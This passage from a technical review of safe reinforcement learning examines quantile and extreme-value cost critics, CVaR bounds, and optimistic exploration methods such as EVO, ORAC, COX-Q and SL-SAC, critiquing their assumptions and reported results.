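Despite these problems in the tail, quantile learning can estimate the mean better than a method that learns only the mean. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (Rowland, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on nine small problems without neural networks, using 128 quantiles, 1,000 updates and 1,000 repetitions. With the best learning rate for each method, quantile learning had lower error when rewards had heavy tails, and also when only the transitions were random. In the fully deterministic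 problem, learning the mean directly was far better.

Their explanation is that a quantile update has a limited size, so one extreme value cannot move the estimate far. This may partly explain why the quantile version of WCSAC controlled the mean cost better than the Gaussian version in Safety Gym. But the limit is harmful when the extreme value is the event the critic needs to learn about. In the chain, a cost of 100 moves a quantile estimate of zero no further than a cost of 1 does.

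### Oversampling and its correction

When data on costly transitions are scarce, the algorithm can train on them more often, but this biases the critic unless the algorithm corrects for it. Suppose each costly transition in the chain is ten times as likely to enter a batch as an ordinary one. The costly share at each step then rises from 1% to 10/109, or about 9.2%. Without a correction, the critic learns the costs of a much more dangerous task, in which 62% of episodes are costly. A mean-cost critic would estimate a cost of 62 instead of 9.6, and the policy would be far too cautious.

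Costly transitions are sampled ten times as often, so the correction gives each one a tenth of the normal weight in the loss. This makes the average update correct again and less noisy. But the best solution for a critic with 32 levels is still 32 zeros, because the corrected loss equals the original loss on average. Without the correction, the same critic would represent the cost but overestimate the risk.

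The bias arises because the algorithm selects transitions by their outcome. If it instead oversamples dangerous states and actions regardless of what happened next, the share of costly outcomes after each action stays correct. This can still distort the multiplier in a method like WCSAC, which averages its tail estimate over the batch. The algorithm should then update the multiplier from a separate batch drawn without oversampling, or from the costs of complete episodes.

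### A bound on the error in CVaR

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, relate the error in CVaR to the error in the quantiles. Their algorithm, SL-SAC, has an implicit quantile network as its cost critic. For a given state and action, let δ be the root mean square difference between the true and predicted quantiles, taken over all levels from 0 to 1. Then

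|true CVaR − predicted CVaR| ≤ δ/√α

The bound holds because the error in CVaR is at most the average quantile error in the worst share α, and this average is at most the root mean square error there. The total squared error in the tail cannot exceed the total over the whole distribution, which gives the factor 1/√α. The bound is about 3.2δ at α = 0.1 and about 1.4δ at α = 0.5, the level in SL-SAC's main experiments.

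The bound holds for a distribution of any shape, provided δ is finite. It assumes that the algorithm averages enough quantiles to calculate the predicted CVaR accurately. It applies to the discounted cost from one state and action, not to the episode cost.

For the critic that predicts only zeros in the ten-step chain, δ is 30.9 at the first step, so the bound is 98. The actual error is 96, almost as large as the bound allows. However, we can't use the bound as a safeguard unless we know δ, and calculating δ requires the true distribution.

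Keswani and colleagues acknowledge this. In theory, a designer could guarantee the constraint by lowering the cost limit by δ/√α. They leave the limit unchanged in their experiments, partly because the bound is a worst case and partly because the critic's Huber loss quickly becomes low, which they take as a sign that the predicted distribution is close to the true one.

The chain shows why that inference is unsafe. With the plain quantile loss averaged over all levels, a perfect critic has a loss of 0.495 at the last step, and a critic that predicts only zeros has a loss of 0.5. At the first step, the perfect critic's loss is 4.3, while the all-zero critic's is still 0.5. The all-zero critic has the lower loss there because its targets come from its own predictions, which already leave out most of the risk. A critic can be consistent with its own predictions, and so have a low loss, even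 when those predictions are wrong.

Keswani and colleagues also derive upper bounds on the true CVaR under two constraints with limit d. The bound is d + δ/√α if the predicted CVaR is within the limit, and (d + δ)/α if only the predicted mean is. The first bound is always lower, which they present as an advantage of constraining CVaR. But both bounds use the same quantile critic, so the comparison does not show that a quantile critic is better than a mean-cost critic. In the chain, a mean-cost critic has no error, so with a limit of 10 and α = 0.1, constraining the mean guarantees a CVaR of at most 100, while constraining the quantile critic's CVaR guarantees at most 108.

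### Checking predictions against observed costs

A more reliable test compares the critic's predictions with measured costs rather than bootstrapped estimates. The tester fixes the policy, runs it many times from the same state and action, and records the discounted cost of each run. If the quantiles are well calibrated and the cost distribution is continuous, about 5% of runs should exceed the predicted 0.95 quantile.

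Whether a critic passes the test depends on the quantile level. In the chain, the critic that predicts only zeros would pass at level 0.9, because the true quantile there is also zero. It would fail at 0.95, because 9.6% of runs have a cost above its prediction. In 400 runs, the tester would expect about 20 costs above the prediction but find about 38.

Comparing the predicted CVaR with the average of the worst tenth of runs would reveal the error sooner, because this comparison accounts for the size of the costs. Even 100 runs would typically include nine or ten with a cost of 100, while the predicted CVaR would be zero. If the costly event happened in only one run in 1,000, the tester would need several thousand runs to see it more than a few times.

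## Fitting the tail with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory estimates the probability of very rare, large costs by extrapolation. A researcher fits a curve to the fairly high costs and uses it to estimate how likely much higher ones are. The estimate depends on the formula for the curve as well as the data.

### The Weibull tail in QCPO

Quantile Constrained Policy Optimization (QCPO), the baseline in TQPO's experiments, fits such a curve. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, limit the probability that the discounted cost exceeds the budget d to a chosen value ε, such as 0.1. This is the same as keeping the quantile at level 1 − ε within d. A quantile critic with fixed levels estimates that quantile in each state. Two further networks then fit a Weibull distribution to the critic's four highest quantiles:

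P(Z > x) = exp(−(x/ℓ)^m)

The scale ℓ stretches the curve, and the shape m sets how fast the tail decays. The distribution is exponential at m = 1. At m = 2 the tail decays about as fast as a Gaussian's, and when m is below 1 it decays more slowly than an exponential tail.

The idea comes from large deviation theory, which describes how quickly the probability of an unusually high average falls as the number of terms grows. The speed depends on a "rate function". Jung and colleagues consider this function too hard to derive for accumulated cost, so they assume it has the form (x/ℓ)^m and learn ℓ and m for every state. Their critic therefore learns the rate of decay within an assumed family of curves, whereas a Gaussian critic fixes both the family and the rate.

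Suppose the critic predicts a cost of 10 at level 0.85 and 20 at level 0.95. A Weibull curve through both points has m = 0.66 and gives a cost of about 38 at level 0.99, while a Gaussian gives about 31. Both curves fit the two predictions exactly, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of distribution.

QCPO takes the constrained quantile directly from the critic, not from the fitted curve. It uses the curve to estimate the probability density, which TQPO drops from its gradient. QCPO weights each transition's error, c + γq(s') − q(s), by how likely the remaining cost is to bring the total exactly to the quantile q(s). The theory behind this update assumes deterministic transitions and a cost distribution that rises smoothly from zero with no gaps or upper limit, so any task with a maximum cost violates its assumptions.

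The experiments used navigation tasks based on Safety Gym, with a budget of 15, ten seeds, and targets of 10% and 20% for the share of episodes over budget. PPO-Lagrangian kept its mean cost near 15, but 30% to 35% of its episodes exceeded the budget. QCPO stayed close to its target in all four tasks and WCSAC in only one, although WCSAC's CVaR constraint should be stricter than a limit on the quantile. QCPO also has a memory network that receives past costs, while WCSAC's policy receives only the current state, so the tail model may not explain the whole difference.

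A more direct test replaced the Gaussian in WCSAC with a Weibull tail. In DynamicEnv, the Weibull version met both targets and the original did not. This is good evidence against the Gaussian version, but the Weibull tail presumably had to be fitted to upper quantiles. If so, the critic's training changed along with the shape of its tail.

### The generalised Pareto distribution

Extreme value theory gives a better reason for choosing a particular family of curves. Choose a threshold u and consider only the costs above it. The excess is the amount by which such a cost exceeds u. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem states that, as u approaches the highest possible cost, the distribution of the excess approaches a generalised Pareto distribution:

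P(excess ≤ x) = 1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

At ξ = 0 the formula becomes 1 − exp(−x/σ), the exponential distribution. The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess (this σ is not the weight function of the distortion measures). The shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. If ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than −σ/ξ. If ξ is positive, the tail has no upper limit. If ξ is 1 or more, the tail is so heavy that the mean and CVaR are infinite.

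The quantile of the excess at level p is

q_p = (σ/ξ) × [(1 − p)^(−ξ) − 1]

The table shows this quantile for a scale of 10.

| Shape ξ | Excess at level 0.75 | Excess at level 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 10 | 18 |
| 0 | 13.9 | 46.1 |
| 0.2 | 16.0 | 75.6 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 180 |

The shape parameter makes little difference at level 0.75, but it changes the result tenfold at level 0.99, which is in the far tail that the method is supposed to estimate.

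The theorem's main condition, as stated in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024), is that the maximum of many independent draws, suitably shifted and scaled, must have a limiting distribution. A wide range of distributions meet this condition, but the 90/10 example does not, because its highest value has a probability of one tenth. Costs that count violations over at most 1,000 steps also have a highest value, which rules out a positive shape in the limit, though a positive shape may still fit well over the range of costs that occur in practice. The draws must also come from one distribution, whereas a policy's cost distribution changes during training.

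Nor does the theorem say how high the threshold must be. Davar and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off. A low threshold gives a biased fit, because ordinary costs do not follow the Pareto formula, while a high one leaves few excesses and makes the estimates noisy. Their algorithm tries 20 thresholds between the quantiles at 0.79 and 0.98, tests the fit at each, and takes the lowest one above which the tests find no problem. It then calculates CVaR as

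CVaR_α = u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

where s is the share of costs above u divided by α. If no threshold gives an acceptable fit, the algorithm goes back to averaging the worst observed costs.

Davar and colleagues tested the method on simulated costs with α = 0.002 and 2,000 episodes per update, so a plain average of the tail would use only four episodes. The Pareto version approached the best policy faster, and its advantage was larger when the tail was heavier. The simulated costs followed a Pareto distribution exactly, which favours the method, but the Pareto version also did better in a more realistic problem of hedging a stock option. The policy in each experiment had a single adjustable parameter. They estimate gradients by changing one parameter at a time, which would be impractical for a neural network.

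### A Pareto tail inside the critic

NS and colleagues use the Pareto distribution in a quantile critic. Their extreme-valued actor-critic (EVAC) negates the reward instead of using a separate cost, so very low returns form the upper tail. It minimises the CVaR of the negated return.

EVAC uses the critic's 0.96 quantile as the threshold, and two networks predict the shape and scale of the tail above it for every state and action. To build a target, EVAC samples from the distribution at the next state. With probability 0.96 it uses a quantile from below the threshold. Otherwise it draws an excess from the Pareto distribution and adds it to the threshold. It then discounts the result, subtracts the immediate reward, and trains the critic by quantile regression.

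EVAC's weakness is that it fits the Pareto distribution to the critic's own quantiles above 0.96 rather than to observed returns. If those quantiles are all zero, as in the ten-step chain with 32 levels, every excess is zero and there is nothing to extrapolate. Fitting a Pareto tail can smooth noisy upper quantiles, but it cannot recover a risk that the critic has missed. The convergence proof does not address this problem, because it splits the exact distribution at the threshold and leaves out the fitting step.

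NS and colleagues also argue that the Pareto tail reduces noise. They treat the 0.96 quantile as known and apply the standard-error formula for a sample quantile to the excesses alone, which reduces the variance of the 0.99 quantile to 3% of its usual value. But this comparison assumes the same number of samples for both estimates, although only 4% of samples lie above the 0.96 quantile. With the correct number, the variance is 76% of its usual value, and the remaining 24% reduction comes from treating the 0.96 quantile as known. A Pareto fit can still be less noisy because it uses all the excesses to estimate only two numbers, but this formula does not measure that benefit.

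In the main tests, simulated robots had a 5% chance per step of receiving a large penalty whenever they moved too fast or leaned too far. The three baselines used the same critic network without the Pareto tail. NS and colleagues trained five agents per method.

| Task | Risky steps, EVAC | Risky steps, baselines | Total reward, EVAC | Total reward, baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.9% | 17–41% | 1,502 | 638–1,522 |
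| Hopper | 3.7% | 11–56% | 257 | 272–374 |
| Walker2d | 3.0% | 15–20% | 173 | 190–588 |

EVAC avoided the risky behaviour far more often, but in two of the three tasks it earned the lowest reward. Its CVaR was the best in all three, though the margin was smaller than the standard deviation across its five agents. From the definition, these CVaR figures appear to come from the critics' predictions, which would make them weak evidence of safety.

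NS and colleagues compared predicted returns with measured ones, a check that most work on cost critics omits. In HalfCheetah, the average gap between the predicted and measured distributions was 15 for EVAC and 38 to 58 for the baselines. The difference between EVAC and the baselines was even larger in the other tasks. However, each critic predicted the returns of its own policy, and returns are easier to predict when a policy is cautious and rarely risks a penalty.

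In HalfCheetah, lowering the threshold from the 0.96 quantile to the 0.90 quantile raised the share of risky steps from 2.9% to 35%. NS and colleagues attribute this to a worse Pareto approximation at the lower threshold, which is consistent with the theorem. But the reported CVaR was better at 0.90, so which threshold gave the safer agent depends on the measure.

### EVO's constraint on cost

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to a separate cost. Its algorithm, EVO, updates the policy within a trust region, as CPO does, and uses ordinary critics for the mean reward and mean cost. EVO models the tail with a single Pareto distribution, rather than one for each state, and fits it to the accumulated costs in its sample.

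The threshold is the mean cost. EVO collects the N excesses Y₁, …, Y_N above the mean and finds the shape and scale that make them most probable. This is maximum-likelihood estimation, and the quantity it maximises is

−N ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) × Σ ln(1 + ξYᵢ/σ)

The constraint then adds a quantile of the excess to the mean:

E[C] + q_p ≤ d

Gao and colleagues discount C in their formulas, but their experiments use a budget of 25, which is the usual Safety-Gymnasium limit on undiscounted episode cost.

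Suppose the fit gives a shape of 0.2 and a scale of 10, and p is 0.75. Then q_p is about 16 (see the table of excesses), so a budget of 25 allows a mean cost of about 9. If 40% of episodes cost more than the mean, EVO's constraint allows a quarter of those, or 10% of all episodes, to exceed the budget. By the CVaR formula, the average cost of this worst tenth is about 41. A policy can therefore satisfy the constraint without being tail-safe, even when the Pareto fit is perfect.

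The published update gives no formula for how q_p changes with the policy, so the term apparently acts as a constant within each step. In that case, EVO solves CPO's problem with a lower mean budget, 9 instead of 25 in this example. The size of the reduction depends on the tail, but the update cannot identify which actions cause the extreme costs.

The reduction is also temporary. EVO sets p through an "exploitation range" ν, the share of all episodes whose cost lies between the mean and the constrained quantile (0.3 in the example). It raises ν while the mean cost is above the budget and lowers it while the mean is below. With a mean of 9 and a budget of 25, ν falls, the tail term shrinks, and the mean cost can rise again. If training continues long enough, ν reaches zero and only the constraint on the mean remains. The time this takes depends on the learning rate for ν.

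Placing the threshold at the mean is hard to reconcile with the theorem, which describes the limit of high thresholds. The mean of a symmetric distribution is its median, and the mean of an exponential distribution is its 0.63 quantile. Both are below the lowest threshold that Davar and colleagues consider. Most excesses above the mean come from episodes with moderately high costs, and these episodes largely determine the shape and scale that EVO uses for the rare episodes with very high costs. A threshold at the mean does provide more data, since a third to a half of the episodes may exceed it.

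### Reusing old costs and replaying extreme ones

Even so, excesses become scarce as the policy improves, so EVO adds costs from older policies. It corrects them by multiplying each cost by the importance ratio, which is the probability of the action under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one.

Standard practice is to leave the cost unchanged and weight the sample by the ratio. If an old episode cost 40 and the ratio is 0.5, a weighted fit would count it as half an observation of 40, whereas EVO counts it as a full observation of 20, which is below the budget. At a ratio of 2, EVO records a cost of 80 that never occurred. Multiplying the costs by the ratio gives the right mean but distorts the tail, which the fit is meant to estimate. If every old episode cost exactly 40 and the ratios were 0.5 and 1.5 equally often, the adjusted data would contain costs of 20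 and 60, a spread that comes entirely from the correction. The ratio as printed also covers only one action, although an accumulated cost depends on all the actions that follow.

The variance of the Pareto estimates rises when EVO fits without the old samples, as Gao and colleagues expected, but a lower variance does not show that the estimates are correct. The variance theorem for EVO makes the same comparison as the EVAC theorem and also assumes equal sample sizes.

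EVO also replays extreme samples more often. It fits a second Pareto distribution to unusually good rewards and gives each sample a priority equal to the sum of its levels in the two distributions. A sample at level 0.9 for cost and 0.3 for reward has a priority of 1.2, so it enters training batches three times as often as a sample with a priority of 0.4. Gao and colleagues describe no weight to correct for selecting samples by their outcome, so the critics probably overestimate both cost and reward, and only the overestimate of cost is cautious. Removing the priorities still made performance worse in their tests.

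### The evidence for zero violations

Gao and colleagues tested EVO on four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and four speed-limit tasks, with 10 million training steps, six seeds and a cost budget of 25. The main baselines were CPO, WCSAC, and two methods called Sauté and Simmer, which add information about the remaining budget to the state.

EVO's results are good by the standard of a mean constraint. In the navigation tasks, its average cost started above the budget, quickly fell below it and stayed there. In the speed tasks, its average cost was below the budget throughout. EVO earned about as much reward as CPO and more than Sauté and WCSAC. CPO exceeded the budget in the point goal task, and WCSAC exceeded it in the car circle and HalfCheetah tasks.

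The paper also claims zero constraint violations during training. The curves cannot show this for individual episodes, because they plot average cost, and even the 90/10 policy has an average well below 25.

The theorem behind the claim also concerns the average. It bounds the mean cost of the next policy by

d − q_p + (an error term that grows with the size of the policy change)

If q_p is at least as large as the error term, the mean cost stays within the budget. This improves on CPO, whose bound lacks the −q_p, but it allows any number of episodes to exceed the budget as long as the others have low enough costs. A second theorem bounds the probability that an episode exceeds the budget, and this bound is lower than the one for a mean constraint but not zero. The rule that adjusts ν does not keep q_p as large as the guarantee requires.

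Gao and colleagues report the violation rate, the share of episodes over budget, only as part of a combined score, which is the average return divided by the sum of that rate and a small constant. They normalise the scores, and in each task the five methods' scores add up to about 1. EVO has the highest score in seven of the eight tasks and is just behind Sauté in the eighth. If the constant is small, a method with no violations should score far higher than methods with some. But in the Ant speed task, EVO scores 0.250, Sauté 0.245 and CPO 0.132. Without the separate violation rates, we can't tell whether EVO did have violations or whether the constant or the normalisation hides most of the difference.

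In one ablation, Gao and colleagues replaced the Pareto fit with a constant quantile term, and the policy met the constraint but earned less reward. If the constant was added to the mean cost, this version was CPO with a permanently lower budget. EVO may have earned more because its tail term shrinks during training, which frees part of the budget. In that case, its higher reward is little evidence that it estimated the tail well.

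### Goodness of fit and small samples

Gao and colleagues checked the fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative probabilities. They report that the Pareto distribution fitted the extreme costs more accurately than a Gaussian across the eight tasks. A Gaussian is a weak baseline for skewed costs that cannot be negative. The statistic is also insensitive to the far tail, because a curve that is correct for the lowest 99% of costs has a gap of at most 0.01, however wrong it is about the highest 1%.

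They acknowledge that the fit may be poor when extreme costs differ little from normal ones, because the theorem requires a sufficiently large threshold. They suggest applying a nonlinear transformation that widens the difference before fitting. A higher threshold would address the cause more directly but would need more data than EVO uses.

The main experiments fitted the Pareto distribution to 20 samples. EVO satisfied its constraint with as few as 10 in the point circle task, but needed more than 20 to do so consistently in the point goal task. Such small samples give very imprecise estimates of the far tail. With 20 excesses and a true shape of 0.2, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.27 for the shape. If the scale stays at 10, changing the shape by one standard error in either direction gives an excess between about 13 and 20 at level 0.75, but between about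 40 and 160 at level 0.99. EVO's success with 10 samples may therefore mean that it relies only on moderate quantiles, or that the tail term has little influence on the final policy.

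## Exploration and ensembles in off-policy methods of 2025 and 2026

However a critic models the tail, it learns from the data the agent collects, and its errors influence what the agent collects. An underestimated cost can be corrected once the agent tries the action and incurs the cost, but an overestimate may persist because the agent avoids the action and never collects the data that would correct it. A tail constraint increases the risk of persistent overestimates because it penalises the highest quantiles, which are hard to estimate early in training. The agent can then settle into an overly cautious policy that stays safe only by doing very little.

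McCarthy and colleagues, in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate the problem in a small maze with two routes to a goal. The short route passes through a cell that has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is there, and the agent can't see the guard in advance. The long route always has a cost of 4. The budget on the episode cost is 5, and α is 0.05.

When the guard appears in 15% of episodes, the short route has a mean cost of 4.7, so a mean constraint allows it. Its CVaR at 0.05 is 20, so only the long route satisfies the tail constraint. Ignoring a small bonus placed on the way, the long route earns at least 16 more than never reaching the goal. WCSAC learned to take the long route in only six of ten training runs, and in three of ten when the guard appeared in 10% of episodes. McCarthy and colleagues found that WCSAC could get stuck taking neither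 route, which they attribute to overestimating the long route's cost. SAC-Lagrangian took the short route every time.

### Optimistic data collection in ORAC

Their algorithm, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), keeps WCSAC's training updates and changes only the actions that the agent tries while collecting data. It trains several critics and, where they disagree, assumes that the reward is higher and the cost lower than their average:

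optimistic reward = mean of the reward critics + β_R × their standard deviation

optimistic cost quantile = mean of the cost critics − β_C × their standard deviation

The constants β_R and β_C set the degree of optimism. Averaging the optimistic quantiles in the worst share α gives an optimistic CVaR, written Ĉ here. A separate exploratory policy then aims to increase

optimistic reward − λ̄Ĉ, where λ̄ = max(0, λ − (d − Ĉ))

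Suppose λ is 2 and two cost critics estimate every tail quantile of the long route's cost as 6 and 10. Their average CVaR is 8, which is over the budget of 5, and the ordinary penalty is 16. With β_C = 2, the value used in the maze, Ĉ is 4 and λ̄ is 1, so the exploratory policy applies a penalty of only 4. The agent is therefore more likely to try the long route and discover its true cost.

This works only if the critics' estimates differ, and critics trained on the same data can easily make the same error. If both estimate the CVaR at 8, Ĉ is also 8, λ̄ rises to 5, and the exploratory penalty is 40. The agent then explores more cautiously than it would under the ordinary penalty.

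The exploratory policy has the same spread as the learned policy, but ORAC shifts its average action along the gradient of the optimistic objective. A limit δ on the KL divergence between the two policies sets the size of the shift, and δ falls steadily from 4 to zero over training. (The printed formula moves the average action by δ standard deviations, which is four at the start, whereas a KL limit of 4 would allow only about 2.8.) The shift always has the maximum length, even where the critics agree, so their disagreement affects only its direction.

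In the maze, ORAC found the long route in all ten runs with the more frequent guard and in eight of ten with the rarer one. McCarthy and colleagues also report that it learned faster, averaging 230,000 steps with the more frequent guard compared with 308,000 for WCSAC. But they count each failed run as 500,000 steps. WCSAC's six successful runs must have averaged about 180,000, so ORAC was more reliable with that guard but not faster.

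### ORAC's tail costs

McCarthy and colleagues also tested ORAC on modified versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1 from Safety-Gymnasium. Episodes have 400 steps, each longer than in the original tasks. The budget on the undiscounted episode cost is 10, which is the same per step as the usual budget of 25 over 1,000 steps. Each algorithm trained for 5 million steps with ten seeds and was then tested for 100 episodes per seed. WCSAC and ORAC each had five cost critics.

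| Policy | PointGoal1 return | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.25 | PointButton1 return | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 | 16.5 |
| ORAC, α = 0.5 | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 12.4 | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.25 | 32.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
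| ORAC, α = 0.25 | 32.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 12.7 |

In PointGoal1, ORAC and WCSAC performed almost identically, with differences smaller than the standard deviations across seeds. In PointButton1 at α = 0.5, ORAC met its tail constraint and WCSAC did not, but ORAC received slightly less reward. At α = 0.25, ORAC received more reward than WCSAC, but its CVaR exceeded the budget by more. The exploration that kept several runs in the maze from failing therefore made little difference in these tasks.

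No policy in the table is tail-safe on average. CVaR at 0.1 can't be lower than CVaR at 0.25, which is at or above the budget of 10 in every row. For ORAC in PointGoal1, CVaR at 0.1 could equal 10 only if all the episodes in the worst quarter had the same cost. SAC-Lagrangian did not meet its mean constraint, so it is a weak baseline. The tail constraints lowered costs overall more than they changed the shape of the cost distribution. In PointGoal1, CVaR at 0.5 is 1.6 times the mean for SAC-Lagrangian and between 1.7 and 1.9 times the mean for the rest.

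How WCSAC calculates CVaR mattered more than exploration. McCarthy and colleagues used the original calculation in the maze, but in Safety-Gymnasium they replaced its average of upper quantiles with the threshold formula from SRCPO. At α = 0.5, the new formula reduced WCSAC's CVaR at 0.5 from 14.3 to 9.0 in PointGoal1 and from 25.8 to 13.0 in PointButton1, averaged over five seeds.

ORAC did better at a stricter risk level, α = 0.05, in CityLearn, a simulation of a building's energy use. The agent has to keep the indoor temperature comfortable, limit demand on the grid, and store energy in case of a power cut. Each episode lasts a simulated month, and the cost budget is 720. ORAC had a CVaR of 703 and WCSAC had 700, so both were tail-safe on average, and ORAC's return was about 8% better. SAC-Lagrangian had a far better return than either, but its mean cost exceeded the budget. The tail in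 this task is mild, with ORAC's CVaR only 12% above its mean cost, so success here is weak evidence that a method can prevent rare accidents.

### Limiting the cost of exploration in COX-Q

ORAC is designed to produce a safe final policy but does not enforce the budget while it collects data. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) addresses this gap with COX-Q. COX-Q uses optimistic estimates like ORAC's but restricts both the direction and the length of the exploratory shift.

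COX-Q follows only the optimistic reward when the critics' mean cost estimate is within the budget, although its pseudocode keeps the cost penalty in this case too. When the estimate is over budget, COX-Q combines the reward and cost gradients, then corrects the result so that the shift neither lowers the optimistic reward nor raises the optimistic cost.

Suppose an action has two components, the reward gradient is (1, 0) and the cost gradient is (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 0.5, the combined direction is (0.7, −0.4), which would slightly raise the cost. COX-Q changes it to (0.64, −0.48), which leaves the cost unchanged and still raises the reward. With λ = 2, the combined direction is (−0.2, −1.6), which would lower the reward, so COX-Q changes it to (0, −1.6). This guards directly against timidity, because exploration never moves towards actions with a lower estimated reward, however high λ rises.

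COX-Q then chooses the longest permitted step that keeps the mean cost estimate within the limit. If the estimate is 8, the limit is 10 and a full step would add 4, it takes half a step. If the estimate is already over the limit and the step would raise it further, COX-Q sets the step to zero. The agent still follows its ordinary policy, so the rule limits only the cost that exploration adds. COX-Q also adjusts the maximum step according to the costs of recent transitions. The printed rule would lengthen the step when recent costs are too high, presumably because of a sign error. Li and colleagues acknowledge that none of this controls costs while the critics are inaccurate, as they often are early in training.

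### Dropping the lowest cost quantiles

COX-Q pools and sorts the quantiles of its five cost critics. In the tasks with a speed limit, it drops the lowest ones before building the training targets. The idea comes from truncated quantile critics, a method that drops the highest reward quantiles because an actor tends to choose actions whose reward the critic overestimates. With costs, the actor tends to choose actions whose cost is underestimated, so COX-Q drops the lowest quantiles instead.

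Each cost critic has 25 quantiles in these tasks, so the pool has 125, and the truncation setting is 5. COX-Q removes 4% of the pool if this setting is the total number dropped, or 20% if it is the number dropped per critic, as in the original method for rewards.

Truncation keeps every high value but gives it more weight. In the 90/10 example, dropping the lowest 20% raises the probability of a cost of 100 from 0.1 to 0.125. The mean rises from 10 to 12.5 and CVaR at 0.5 rises from 20 to 25, while CVaR at 0.1 stays at 100. Bootstrapping can then repeat the increase at every step. Suppose the costly event is ten steps away and nothing before then indicates whether it will happen. Ignoring discounting, the estimated probability at the start would be about 0.93 with 20% truncation and 0.15 with 4%.

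The critic therefore becomes more cautious about risks it has already detected, but truncation cannot reveal a risk it has missed.

In the navigation tasks, COX-Q keeps all quantiles because Li and colleagues found that truncation can slow learning when rewards and costs are rare. It trains the actor and the multiplier on a cautious upper estimate of the CVaR at 0.5. It uses optimistic cost estimates to collect data and pessimistic ones to improve the policy.

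### COX-Q's results

Li and colleagues trained COX-Q with ten seeds on four speed-limit tasks and five navigation tasks. In the speed-limit tasks, its average test cost quickly fell almost to zero, which is consistent with a critic that overestimates cost. Its returns were still high, and in the middle and late stages of training its average cost during data collection stayed near or below the budget, which is 5 in the main text but 25 in the appendix. In the navigation tasks, with a budget of 10 over 400 steps, its returns matched or exceeded those of the other off-policy methods, with the largest advantage in CarButton1, CarButton2 and PointPush1.

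Li and colleagues also compared the critics' cost estimates with the costs in recorded test episodes. In the navigation tasks, COX-Q's average error approached zero during training, while the baselines remained too cautious or fluctuated. This is a useful check of the mean, but a critic that estimates the mean correctly can still misjudge the tail. They do not report the CVaR of episode costs.

The last test used SMARTS, a driving simulator with surrounding traffic. Each unsafe event had a cost of 10, and the limit was 0.01, or about one such event in 1,000 episodes. Each method had one training run, followed by 2,000 test episodes. The table includes CAL, a mean-cost method with a deliberately cautious cost estimate, and a version of ORAC with COX-Q's critics. Unsafe training events are collisions and driving off the road.

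| Scenario | Test collisions: CAL | ORAC | COX-Q | Unsafe training events: CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 186 | 97 | 99 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | 23 | 18 | 12 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | 36 | 28 | 21 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

COX-Q had at most about half as many unsafe events during training as ORAC, though CAL had fewer still. ORAC also ran out of time in 887 of its 2,000 overtaking tests, while COX-Q never did. Optimistic exploration can evidently produce an overly cautious policy when the budget is almost zero, and COX-Q may have avoided this because it does not trade away reward. But each method was trained only once, so the difference could also be due to chance. No method met the limit. COX-Q's best result was at the intersection, where it had 14 unsafe events in 2,000 episodes, about seven times the permitted rate.

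### A multiplier that follows observed tail costs

Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic (SL-SAC), from Keswani and colleagues, explores through its reward critics instead of a separate policy. It trains three pairs of reward critics and adds a little random noise to all their weights at each update. The noise is meant to keep the critics different from one another and stop them from settling on solutions that generalise poorly. The algorithm takes the lower estimate within each pair and averages the three results. When Keswani and colleagues used the lowest of all six estimates instead, the agent failed to learn one of the walking tasks, so too much pessimism about reward can also stop an agent from improving.

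The cost critic is a single implicit quantile network trained without noise. SL-SAC uses its CVaR to penalise actions but not to adjust the multiplier. For that, it keeps the costs of recent episodes and applies

λ ← max(0, λ + η(CVaR of the recent episode costs − d))

where η is a learning rate. Researchers had already updated multipliers from the average cost of completed episodes, and SL-SAC applies the same idea to the tail.

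This rule avoids several problems with WCSAC's multiplier. It uses the undiscounted episode cost, so the budget doesn't need to be converted. It includes differences between starting states and doesn't average the tails of different states. With a representative sample from the ten-layout example, this rule would raise λ, whereas WCSAC would lower it.

The actor still depends on the critic, and no value of λ helps if the critic's estimate leaves out the risk, as in the ten-step chain. The sample of recent episodes may also, by chance, contain no rare costs. When it does contain one, that cost affects many updates, because SL-SAC updates λ at every time step. If it kept the last 20 episodes of 1,000 steps each, one costly episode would affect 20,000 updates.

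The experiments used α = 0.5, which is lenient enough that even the 90/10 policy would meet the budget of 25. Keswani and colleagues also assume a generalised Pareto tail and derive a bound on how often the cost from a given state and action exceeds its limit. For an exponential tail at α = 0.5, the bound is 18%.

SL-SAC also holds λ fixed for the first 100,000 steps, which gives the cost critic time to reduce its early errors before the penalty can grow. Keswani and colleagues did not test the effect of this delay separately.

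### SL-SAC's costs and returns

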